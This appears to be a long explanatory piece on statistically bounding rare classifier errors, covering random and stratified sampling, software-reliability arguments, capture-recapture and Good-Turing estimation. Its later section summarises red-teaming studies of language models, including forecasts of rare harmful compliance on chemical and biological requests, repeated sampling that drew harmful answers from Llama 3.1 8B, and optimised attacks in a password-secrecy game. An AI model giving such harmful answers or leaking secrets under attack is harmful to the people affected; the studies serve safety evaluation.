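Agreement between models is a weak test for rare errors, though it can still be useful evidence. Volkov and colleagues looked at images that GPT-5.4 and the image model SigLIP2-g labeled the same way. Judged by the new human labels, the shared answer was wrong 4.7% of the time, more than nine times the error rate of the classifier with five errors in 1,000 predictions.

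*From Images to Tasks* (2026) directly checks a model used to settle disputes. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro listed the abilities that various tasks require, and GPT-5.6 Sol decided the cases where they differed. A person's agreement with GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.58, on a similar scale to the lexicographers', while the first two models' agreement with each other was 0.68. The person saw only a sample of disputed tasks, weighted towards the strongest disagreements, so these figures don't show that the models resemble each other more than they resemble people.

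A judge is more useful if it has evidence that the classifier lacked. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), GPT-4o chose the better of two answers to maths problems. Its accuracy was 75% or 88% without tools, depending on the instructions, and about 93% when it could check facts, run code and verify calculations. These tools help less with subjective labels. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) presents a method that replaces people's labels for emotion or morality with a language model's when the two differ. If researchers counted a classifier's errors against the new labels, they would partly be measuring its agreement with the language model.

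Another approach is to accept that the judge is imperfect and correct the total. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of correct and false flags into the estimate. The simplest correction of this kind, using the same symbols as before, is

estimated error rate = (share of predictions flagged − f) / (s − f)

For 25 flags among 1,000 predictions, with s at 100% and f at 2%, this gives about five errors, which is correct. But if f were 1.5%, the same 25 flags would imply about ten errors, and if it were 2.4%, they would imply only one. Testing the judge on 1,000 predictions already known to be correct would still leave f uncertain by about 0.9 percentage points either way. Even a perfect estimate of the total would not identify which of the 25 flags are real errors, so someone who wants to study or repair the errors still has to check the flags one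 by one.

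## How low an error rate can random checking establish?

Even an oracle that never makes a mistake can check only a limited number of predictions. Suppose a person checks a random sample of n confident predictions and finds every one correct. If the classifier's true error rate on such predictions is p, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, the sample rules out any p for which this chance is 5% or less:

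(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So if n random checks turn up no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The costs below use the 7.5 cents a page from Ipeirotis's example of student interns.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Cost |
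|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $22 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $225 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | $2,250 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | $225,000 |

A sample of 3,000 predictions with no errors is therefore compatible with an error rate of 0.1%, or a million errors in a billion confident predictions. To lower that upper bound to 1,000 errors, the reviewers would need to check 3 million predictions and find no errors.

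A good classifier can also fail the test. One with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the rate in the second row, would pass 2,995 checks without an error only 22% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, it would need a true error rate of about one in 28,000.

### If the sample contains errors

The same reasoning works when the reviewer finds k errors. The sample then rules out any error rate at which k or fewer errors would turn up at most 5% of the time. For one error, the limit is the p that solves

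(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

which is about 4.74/n. This is the exact binomial bound, and it rises with each further error:

| Errors found in 3,000 checks | Observed rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.57% |

The reviewer has to fix the sample size in advance. Suppose a firm plans 2,995 checks, finds one error and continues to 4,742 checks, the number at which one error is still compatible with the 0.1% claim. A classifier with an error rate of exactly 0.1% then has two chances to pass, and passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

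The 95% describes how reliably the procedure avoids passing a classifier whose error rate is above the bound. It is easy to misread as the probability that this classifier's error rate is below the bound. If a firm tested 100 classifiers whose error rates were all slightly above 0.1%, about five would have clean samples, and the firm would wrongly conclude that those five had error rates below 0.1%. How far to trust a classifier that passes depends partly on how common good classifiers were to begin with, which the sample can't show. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way to certify AI systems for regulators, warns that the law has to allow for the remaining chance that a certified system is worse than its certificate states.

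That framework uses a more cautious formula, Hoeffding's inequality. After 3,000 checks that find no errors, it gives an upper limit of 2.2% on the error rate, compared with 0.1% from the rule of three. The paper acknowledges that, as a result, developers might have to retrain or abandon models that are in fact safe enough.

### Groups too rare to appear in the sample

A low overall error rate can hide a group that the classifier always gets wrong. Suppose it labels every white dog "cat", and white dogs make up one in 10,000 of its confident "cat" predictions. The chance that a random sample of 3,000 contains no white dog is

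(1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.74

So about three times out of four, the reviewer won't see any of the mislabelled white dogs. The bound of 0.1% would still be correct, because these mistakes add only 0.01 percentage points to the error rate. But a billion such predictions would include 100,000 mislabelled white dogs. The reviewer would have to check about 30,000 photos for a 95% chance of drawing one, and could easily dismiss it as a fluke.

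A reviewer who suspects that the classifier mislabels white dogs can sample them separately. If 299 checks find no errors, they rule out an error rate of 1% on the group. Finding that many white dogs by random sampling would take about 3 million photos, so the reviewer needs another way to find them. Someone also has to think of checking white dogs.

### Sampling where errors are likely

Stratified sampling, which Attenberg and colleagues used for their random checks, can estimate the error rate more precisely with the same number of checks. The tester checks more inputs in the groups where errors seem likely, then weights each group's error rate by the group's size so that the extra checks don't inflate the overall rate.

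Consider a pool of 100,000 confident predictions that contains 100 errors. Some warning signal flags 5,000 of them as suspicious, and the tester checks 500 flagged predictions and 500 others. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated and the true number of errors:

| Method, with 1,000 checks | Standard error | Random checks needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 100 | 1,000 |
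| Stratified, 80 of the errors flagged | 67 | about 2,200 |
| Stratified, 5 of the errors flagged | 134 | about 550 |

Even a very good signal only halves the work here, because it misses 20 errors, which are scattered among 95,000 unflagged predictions. Checking 500 of those predictions at random has a 90% chance of finding none of the errors, and if the tester does find one, it counts as 190 in the estimate. In the last row, the signal flags 5% of the pool and catches 5% of the errors, which is no better than chance, so the tester would have done better to ignore it.

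Importance sampling takes this further and gives every input its own probability q of selection on each draw. The estimate corrects for the unequal chances by counting each error found as 1/q errors:

estimated number of errors = (1/n) × sum of 1/q over the draws that turn out to be errors

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) uses a refined version that never draws the same input twice and can update the probabilities as labels come in. A second model, the surrogate, predicts where the tested classifier is likely to be wrong. On two simpler image collections, the method needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for an equally precise estimate of the classifier's average loss (a penalty that is largest for confident errors). On CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes, it needed about half as many.

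The choice of surrogate is crucial for high-confidence errors. The simplest option is to use the tested classifier's own uncertainty, but in one experiment this did worse than random sampling. Another test shows why. The classifier's own scores underestimated the loss on some confident errors by orders of magnitude. Such errors are unlikely to be selected, so most samples miss them and the estimate comes out too low. Occasionally a sample includes one, and its large weight pushes the estimate far too high. The estimate is right on average but unreliable for anyone who draws only one sample.

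A group of separately trained networks flagged most of these errors as doubtful. A random forest, a simpler model built from many decision trees, was the best surrogate in the experiment where the classifier's own uncertainty had failed. Kossen and colleagues suggest it helped because it made different mistakes from the network under test.

Prediction-powered inference uses a second model in another way. The model labels the entire pool, which gives a provisional error rate for the classifier. People then label a random sample, and their labels correct the provisional rate:

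error rate ≈ provisional rate + average over the sample of (1 if wrong by the human label, otherwise 0) − (1 if wrong by the model's label, otherwise 0)

A poor second model can make this estimate less precise, but it doesn't bias it. The method also helps less with errors that both models make, and accurate models tend to make many of the same errors.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. On CIFAR-100 and another image collection, random sampling estimated average loss better than plain active testing did, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses badly. The combined method beat both in nearly every setting, with up to 500 labels. However, its confidence intervals rely on a large-sample approximation, and the paper leaves guarantees for small budgets to future work. Such an approximation is a weak basis for a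 bound when errors are so rare that a sample contains one or none.

### The argument from software reliability

Engineers described this limit before it was applied to modern classifiers. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer whose probability of failing on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A computer that just meets this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

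The argument assumes that testers look only at inputs and outputs, that the probability of failure per input stays constant, and that a test takes as long as real operation. Butler and Finelli allow an exception to the last assumption. If a system receives one input a day in operation but can process ten a second in a test, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years.

The slow part of testing a classifier is judging its answers. A classifier seems to fit this exception because a computer can run it on a huge number of photos very quickly, but someone also has to decide whether each answer is right, as Butler and Finelli point out. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that it takes about three billion clean runs to show a failure rate of at most one in a billion. At the interns' speed of 200 pages an hour, judging three billion answers would take 15 million hours.

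The same paper describes how to reduce the sampling for ordinary programs by proving mathematically that a program is correct on most inputs and sampling only the rest. If the proof covers all but 1% of the inputs the program receives, 30 million clean runs are enough. But such a proof needs a formal definition of the right answer, and nobody has one for "hateful page".

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from an observer's prior beliefs and updates them on the test results. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the result is simple. After any period without failure, there is a 50% chance that the system will run for another period of the same length without failing. Applied to a classifier, the formula says that

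chance that the next m predictions are all correct, after n clean checks = n / (n + m)

After 3,000 random checks find no errors, the next 3,000 predictions have a 50% chance of being error-free, and the next 27,000 have a 10% chance.

Other engineers took this work to mean that testing could never establish a failure probability below one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reject any fixed limit, because what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. They add that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubts could now be about whether the test equipment and the oracle were trustworthy.

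Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar arithmetic to tests in which people or programs try to get harmful answers from an AI model. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time is only 7% as likely to give no harmful answers on a public test of 520 prompts as one that gives them 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence for the lower rate. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the figure is 77%, so a clean result barely distinguishes the two. Kaur examined eight sets of tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

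### Can earlier evidence replace some of the checks?

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how this knowledge changes the amount of testing a self-driving car needs. By the classical method, a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles are enough. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the car needs 476 million miles, more than under the classical method.

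These figures are deliberately cautious. The calculation considers every set of prior beliefs that fits the assessor's one statement and uses the least favourable. In that worst case, the car either just meets the ambitious target or is just worse than a human driver. If the assessor is confident to degree θ that the failure rate is at most ε, the number of clean trials needed to show at 95% confidence that it is at most p is about

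n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

The formula works for classifiers too. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that the rate of high-confidence errors is at most one in 100,000. It would then take about 750 clean checks, instead of 2,995, to establish that the rate is at most 0.1%. If the developer were only 10% confident, it would take about 5,200.

The 90% is hard to justify. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, it would be reasonable if the developer's method had met its target in all eight of its earlier uses, on sufficiently similar projects. But someone would have had to check about 300,000 predictions from each of those eight classifiers to know that it met a target of one error in 100,000. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence could come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, but a classifier that sorts photos may have no such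 backup.

A single error can also undo a cautious argument of this kind. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a classifier that decides whether a car should brake, and treats false alarms and missed dangers as separate kinds of failure. The assessor states a prior confidence in the total failure rate but assumes nothing about the rate of each kind. These beliefs allow for the possibility that a good classifier never makes one of the two kinds of error. If the classifier then makes an error of that kind, the worst-case confidence falls to zero, and no amount of error-free testing can restore it. The problem disappears if the assessor can justify a minimum rate above zero for each kind, however small.

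The problem also seems to disappear if the records don't show which kind of failure occurred, because the assessor's confidence can then recover. Salako and Muhammad warn that the recovered confidence may be dangerously optimistic, since it comes only from the missing detail.

### When future inputs are different

All these bounds assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. In the earlier example, white dogs made up one in 10,000 confident "cat" predictions. If a kennel club starts using the classifier and that share rises to one in 100, white dogs alone will cause an error rate of 1%, ten times the bound that 3,000 checks with no errors established for earlier users' photos.

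For this reason, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) requires test cases to include each kind of input in proportion to how often it occurs in use. The test prompts that Kaur examined were not a random sample of what users ask, so a clean result on them gives no direct bound on the rate of harm in ordinary use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly cautions that certificates for AI agents depend on assumptions about the move from test to use, and that audits do not test these assumptions.

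The formulas also require independent draws. Salako and Muhammad say that independence is approximate at best for a car, because consecutive moments of driving are similar. Frames from a single drive, like test sentences from one template, provide less evidence than the same number of independent checks. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops bounds for such cases.

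Zhao and colleagues show that even a small doubt about new conditions can require many more miles of testing. Suppose a car has driven its 69 million clean miles in one city, and its maker wants to use it in another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs no further testing. At 99% confidence, it needs another 19 million clean miles there, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than twice the original test.

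A firm whose inputs keep changing would have to keep drawing new samples. At the interns' rate, 3,000 checks a month would cost only $225. But unless the firm can justify combining the months, each error-free sample shows only that the current error rate is below 0.1%.

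## What does a directed search say about the errors it missed?

A bandit, a coverage search or a paid player checks predictions that seem likely to be wrong, and so usually finds more errors than random checking would. But because the checked predictions aren't a random sample, the results don't give the error rate of the whole pool. Suppose a directed search checks 200 of 10,000 confident predictions and finds 40 errors. The pool's error rate is 0.4% if the search found every error, but about 20%, or some 2,000 errors, if it did no better than chance. The result fits both cases and shows only that the pool contains at least 40 errors.

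Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search for bad behaviour can mislead by finding failures so rare that no user would ever meet them, or by missing real ones because it tests the wrong kind of input.

A search that finds nothing is harder still to interpret. Let s be the search's power, meaning the chance that it would find a certain blind spot if the classifier had it. If a tester starts out believing with probability π that the blind spot exists, then after a clean search

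probability that it exists = π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + 1 − π)

If the probability that a classifier has high-confidence errors of a given kind starts at 50%, a search that finds none lowers it to 9% when the search had a 90% chance of finding such errors, but only to 44% when it had a 20% chance. A tester who doesn't know this chance, s, can't tell which result applies.

### Testing the search on known errors

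The direct way to measure a search's power is to plant errors and count how many it finds. Plumb and colleagues did this by training classifiers with deliberate blind spots. A tester who can't retrain the classifier can instead hide known errors in the pool, such as ones from earlier random checks. If the search finds 16 of 20 hidden errors, its power is about 80%. If it also finds 40 new errors, the pool held an estimated 40/0.8 = 50 new ones, so about ten remain. Twenty hidden errors give only a rough estimate, though. Even a search that finds all 20 could have a power as low as 86%, at 95% confidence.

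The estimate also assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones. In the tests by Plumb and colleagues, the best algorithm's power was 88% on simple drawings but 48% on real photos. A tester who had found 40 natural blind spots would estimate a total of 45 using the first figure and 83 using the second.

Software engineers plant faults by making many small changes to a program, then count how many of the altered versions, or "mutants", their tests catch. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) calls this the best available estimate of the defects that remain after testing. The argument assumes that tests which catch small faults also catch larger ones. Even with that assumption, the paper treats the number of surviving mutants as a way to rank programs, not as a count of their defects.

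*VADE* (2026) used a more realistic test, with 133 real defects in model answers to finance and law tasks. A second worker had exposed each defect by solving the task without seeing the original answer. Inspectors who had both the evidence and the faulty answer found 57% of the defects and missed 32% entirely. Of the 42 they missed, 29 were serious enough that repairing them meant changing the main conclusion. But the test includes only defects that the second worker had exposed, so it can't show how many defects both methods miss.

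### Regions that look clean

A tester can also calculate the chance of missing a blind spot of a given size. Suppose a pool has 50 regions of equal size, and the tester spreads 200 queries evenly, four to a region. If 30% of the confident predictions in one region are wrong, the chance that all four queries land on correct predictions is 0.7^4, or 24%. If ten of the 50 regions have this error rate, two or three of them will typically show no errors. The chance of finding at least one error in every one of the ten is 6%.

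| Error rate in the region | Chance that four queries find no error | Queries needed for a 95% chance of an error | Queries for all 50 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 5 | 250 |
| 30% | 24% | 9 | 450 |
| 10% | 66% | 29 | 1,450 |
| 2% | 92% | 149 | 7,450 |

Sampling the whole pool at random does only a little worse than an even spread. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) reviews a model of software testing in which the chance of finding no error in a region after n random draws is (1 − pθ)^n, where p is the region's share of the pool and θ is its error rate. For the region with 30% errors, that chance is (1 − 0.02 × 0.3)^200, or 30%.

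An adaptive search changes the odds more. Suppose it tries two inputs in every region and abandons the region if both labels are correct. It will abandon a region with 30% errors 49% of the time (0.7^2). If the other 40 regions contain no errors, the two approaches compare as follows:

| | Even spread | Search that abandons regions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found in 200 queries | about 12 | about 36 |
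| Bad regions that look clean (out of 10) | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Share of queries that find an error | 6% | 18% |
| True error rate of the pool | 6% | 6% |

The adaptive search finds three times as many errors because it spends its last 100 queries in regions where it has already found one. It also misses twice as many bad regions. When it abandons a region, the recorded error rate stays at 0% because it makes no more queries there. Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit algorithm would eventually return to such a region as its exploration bonus grew, but a small query budget may run out first.

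### Kinds of error that nobody has seen

These calculations require a guess about how bad the missed regions are. Good-Turing estimation avoids this by using the rare kinds of error that did turn up. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who were working on the German navy's Enigma cipher. The formula is

chance that the next input shows a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / inputs checked

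Suppose we find 12 kinds of error in 1,000 random inputs, and five of them appear only once. The chance that the next input has a new kind of error is about 5/1,000, or 0.5%. Among the next million inputs, about 5,000 would have errors of kinds not found in the sample.

To see why this works, suppose that any one of the 1,000 inputs had come last. It would have revealed a new kind only if no other input showed the same kind, and that is true of exactly five inputs. The other seven kinds don't affect the estimate.

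A related formula from ecology estimates how many kinds remain unseen. It squares the number of kinds seen once and divides by double the number seen twice. If five of the 12 kinds appeared once and two appeared twice, the estimate is 25/4, or about six more kinds. Ecologists treat this estimate as a lower limit.

A sample of 1,000 is small for this purpose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds however common or rare the kinds are. Under that guarantee, an estimate from 1,000 random inputs is within 16 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time, a margin too wide to be useful when the estimate is 0.5%. Narrowing it to half a point would take about a million inputs. The actual error is usually much smaller than the guarantee allows, but with only five kinds seen once, the true chance could easily be 0.2% or 1%.

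The estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides errors into kinds. If every error is its own kind, the estimate equals the observed error rate. If all errors are one kind, it falls to zero as soon as two appear. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found a similar effect with data from wearable motion sensors. They divided 14 activities, such as walking, by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement, which gave 78 groups. Finer divisions left more of the data in groups with few examples, and one with more than 78 groups left about 95% of the data in groups with fewer than five. The tester should therefore define the kinds before looking at the errors, because a definition chosen afterwards can produce almost any result.

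### Why the estimate fails when the search adapts

Böhme applied Good-Turing estimation to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. He treats each route through the code as a species, with routes that end in a crash counted separately. If nothing has crashed so far, a crash would be a new species, so the chance of a new species is an upper limit on the chance of a crash. In one test on image-decoding software, 447 routes had occurred once after 63.6 million inputs, which gives a limit of seven in a million. Twelve hours later, after 124.8 million inputs, 95 routes had occurred once, and the limit was below one in a million.

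Such a limit applies only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate, and it assumes that the chance of generating each species stays constant. A fuzzer with a fixed preference, such as one that always favours programs with loops, meets this assumption. It gives a valid estimate of what that fuzzer will find next, though not of what users will encounter. An adaptive fuzzer violates the assumption because it saves each input that reaches a new route and generates variations on it, which makes neighbouring routes more likely than before.

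In the test on the image software, for example, the fuzzer had found about 5,100 routes after one day, and the ecologists' formula implied about 110 more. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found about 300 more. The formula gives a lower limit, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

Böhme initially found that the estimates performed well and expected the bias to disappear in long runs. Three years later, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) reported that the standard estimates substantially understate the residual risk in an adaptive search. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks acceptable might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk.

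Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, retested two previously proposed types of correction on eight programs. One still gave estimates that were too low, typically by a factor of about 2,600. The other, which averages separate estimates for each saved input, was typically too high by a factor of about 70. An improved version reduced this to about 33. An estimate that is too high is safer, but it makes engineers continue testing longer than necessary.

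Lee and Böhme also fixed a problem that arises even without adaptation. When one input reveals many new things, the ordinary formula counts each separately. In their example, the 100th input reaches a long stretch of new code, and the number of pieces of code seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The formula then gives an impossible probability of about 10. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain something seen only once, which here gives 3 out of 100, or 3%. With a non-adaptive fuzzer, this reduced the estimate's median error to a fifth of its previous value. A classifier's tester has the same problem if they count a single photo as three kinds of error because it shows a white dog, on a sofa, in poor light.

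The Good-Turing estimate can be too low or too high when a search for classifier errors is adaptive. If a bandit finds a new kind of error and then checks 20 similar inputs, it will see very few kinds only once, so the estimate will be close to zero however many kinds remain unfound. A coverage search avoids near-copies, so it sees most kinds only once and the estimate is too high. The simplest remedy is to reserve part of the query budget for random checks and apply the formula only to those.

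### Comparing two teams

Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, estimates the number of missed errors from the overlap between two searches. Suppose Team A finds 40 errors in a pool, Team B finds 30, and ten are the same. Team A's finds can serve as known errors for measuring Team B's power. Team B found ten of the 40, or 25%. If its 30 finds are also 25% of all the errors, then

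total errors ≈ 40 × 30 / 10 = 120

The teams found 60 different errors between them, so about 60 remain. A common adjustment for small samples lowers the total to about 115.

The method assumes that an error found by Team A is no easier for Team B to find than any other. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones. The following pool would produce the same results:

| | Errors in the pool | Found by Team A | Found by Team B | Found by both |
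|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Hard | 240 | 24 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 260 | 40 | 30 | 10 |

The formula still gives 120, less than half the true total. The assumption holds within each row, so the formula would give the right answer for easy and hard errors separately, but the teams don't know which errors are easy and which are hard. Adding 1,000 errors that neither team could find would not change the estimate. The problem is likely to be worse if both teams use the same confidence scores or the same language model to choose inputs.

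Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If one team checks dogs and the other checks cats, their finds will overlap little even if together they find nearly everything. False flags also raise the estimate. If six of Team B's 30 finds are actually correct predictions, the calculation should be 40 × 24 / 10, which gives 96. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) works out a simple case in which one list is complete and correct. If only 80% of the other list is genuine, the estimate is 1/0.8 times the true number, or 25% too high.

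More searchers allow better models. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes such models for software testing, in which some bugs are harder to find and some workers are better at finding them. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), useful estimates need at least four inspectors. But even with four, the overlap between their findings doesn't show anything about errors that none of them could find.

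### Forecasting failures from near misses

Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures of language models by measuring how close a model comes to failing on each prompt. A model may refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply, so each prompt has some probability p of producing the bad behaviour, even if the tester never sees it happen. They convert this probability to a score, −log(−log p), and assume that among the riskiest prompts the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts:

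score of the riskiest prompt among n ≈ c + d × log n

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. As a simplified example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of one in a million (10^−6), and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

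The main test used models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that a prompt would get one specific harmful sentence in reply. They then used the results from 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

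Across all sizes, the share was 72% and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% of forecasts were wrong by an average factor of at least 3,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A smaller test used complete answers instead of one fixed sentence. In that test, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

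For an ordinary classifier, the probability it gives to a wrong label could measure how near a miss was. A person would first have to label the inputs so that the tester knows which labels are wrong.

Measuring p by asking the same question thousands of times takes a lot of compute, which is why the main test relied on a fixed sentence. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute needed by using importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then weight the answers to correct for the change. A directed search can therefore yield a rate when the tester knows exactly how much the search favoured each outcome, but a person hunting for errors rarely knows this.

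This took a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as plain repetition. It also showed how much a single try can miss. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, but to 74% of them at least once when asked each one 10,000 times. Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Angell and colleagues also used 30% of a set of reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. This test was easy because the set contained 25 versions of each request and was split randomly, so nearly every request in the second group had closely related versions in the first. The method also requires access to the model's internals and relies on an automated judge to decide which answers are harmful.

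Forecasts are less reliable when the test lacks a rare kind of input that appears in real use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method of Jones and colleagues to real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts understated the highest risk among 2,050 others by a factor of about 60.

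They reproduced the problem in a game where a language model must keep a password secret. About one prompt in 300 was a specially optimised attack. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while the 891 prompts representing later use usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the scores of ordinary prompts can't predict the effect of an attack that isn't among them.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tuned it so that its highest risks followed the line, which cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the fine-tuning cut the error by a factor of about three and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. But the fine-tuning requires examples of the rare inputs, and they tested the models only on new inputs of the same kinds.

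## Does repairing the errors found also repair errors of other kinds?

The usual way to repair a classifier is to correct the labels of the errors people found, add them to the training data and train the classifier again. Researchers have tested such repairs in four ways. Suppose a developer has retrained the pet classifier on 40 photos of white dogs that it used to label "cat":

| Test | Photos to use | What a good result shows |
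|---|---|---|
| The same errors | The same 40 photos | The classifier has learned these photos, perhaps by heart |
| New cases from the same blind spot | Other white dogs | The repair closed this blind spot |
| Other blind spots | Black cats that it labelled "dog" | The repair reached errors that nobody used for training |
| Ordinary inputs | The usual test photos | The repair did no damage elsewhere |

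Most studies run the second and fourth tests. Few run the third, which is the most informative about errors that nobody has found. "Beat the Machine" provided an early hint in its pattern test, where a model trained on the players' finds did well on similar finds but badly on errors from random checks.

### Retraining on photos that people described

Han and colleagues worked in rounds to repair the classifier that had labeled an airplane "bird" with a score of 0.999. They first trained it on about 1,000 photos of birds, zebras and trains. The test photos also showed airplanes, giraffes and clocks, which the classifier could only get wrong because it had no labels for them.

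Each round used about 1,000 test photos, and five people had described each one. For every photo with a score of at least 0.65, a program made two lists of the most similar photos, one based on the classifier's features and one on the descriptions. If the lists differed greatly, the program treated the classifier's label as suspect. It added the 100 most suspect photos to the training data, labelled with the object that people had mentioned most, and retrained the classifier. The next round used photos not in the training data.

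In one version, the program added only photos of the three missing classes. Accuracy rose from 46% to 83% by the fifth round, when 400 photos had been added, and then levelled off. A version without information about which classes were missing took ten rounds to reach 82%.

This is a good result on new cases from the same blind spots, but the first version's error rate on the original three classes rose from 5.7% to 11.2% over nine rounds. Some increase was likely, because going from three labels to six made new mistakes possible, such as labeling a bird as an airplane. The study didn't test other blind spots, which would have required a kind of object that the program never added.

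About 100 photos of each missing class gave good results, and more than 200 added little. The method takes more work than collecting these photos, because it also needs up to 5,000 descriptions a round. Han and colleagues took theirs from an existing collection. The descriptions supply a label for every test photo, so anyone who had them could find the errors by comparing those labels with the classifier's. The program's choices were also not especially accurate. In the first round of the second version, 55 of the 100 photos it picked came from the missing classes, which made up 51% of the test photos.

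That version still found more errors than the bandit or the coverage search. But with up to 500 added photos, those from the coverage search repaired the classifier better, because they covered the missing classes more evenly. Variety therefore seems to matter for repairing a classifier as well as for mapping its limits.

Many of the errors that remained had lower scores. Before the repair, the median score of wrong labels was 0.82 for photos from the missing classes and 0.65 for photos from the original classes. In the first version, this difference had disappeared by the second round, but the classifier still mislabelled 410 of the 502 photos from the missing classes.

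A lower confidence score helps even when the label stays wrong, because a rule that sends doubtful cases to a person can now catch the error. But people have more cases to review, because the scores of correct predictions also fell in the first few rounds.

### Writing new examples from a description

Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots*, tried to learn more from each error by having a person or GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older language model, explain it. In their example, a classifier labelled a message containing the word "sad" negative, with a score of 0.98. When an attack program replaced "sad" with "dejected", the classifier labelled the message positive, with a score of 0.94. The person or model read both versions and suggested a cause, such as sensitivity to uncommon words, and then a different weakness that might also cause errors. For each suggestion, the person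 or model wrote a new labelled training example.

The new examples added 2% to the training data, from 73 for the smallest task to 2,095 for the largest. Lippmann and colleagues then counted the high-confidence errors of retrained BERT classifiers, with a threshold of 0.65:

| Task | Attack | Errors before | After human data | After language model's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | Synonyms | 952 | 418 | 851 |
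| | Misspellings | 936 | 802 | 882 |
| Is a film review positive? | Synonyms | 1,882 | 1,518 | 1,241 |
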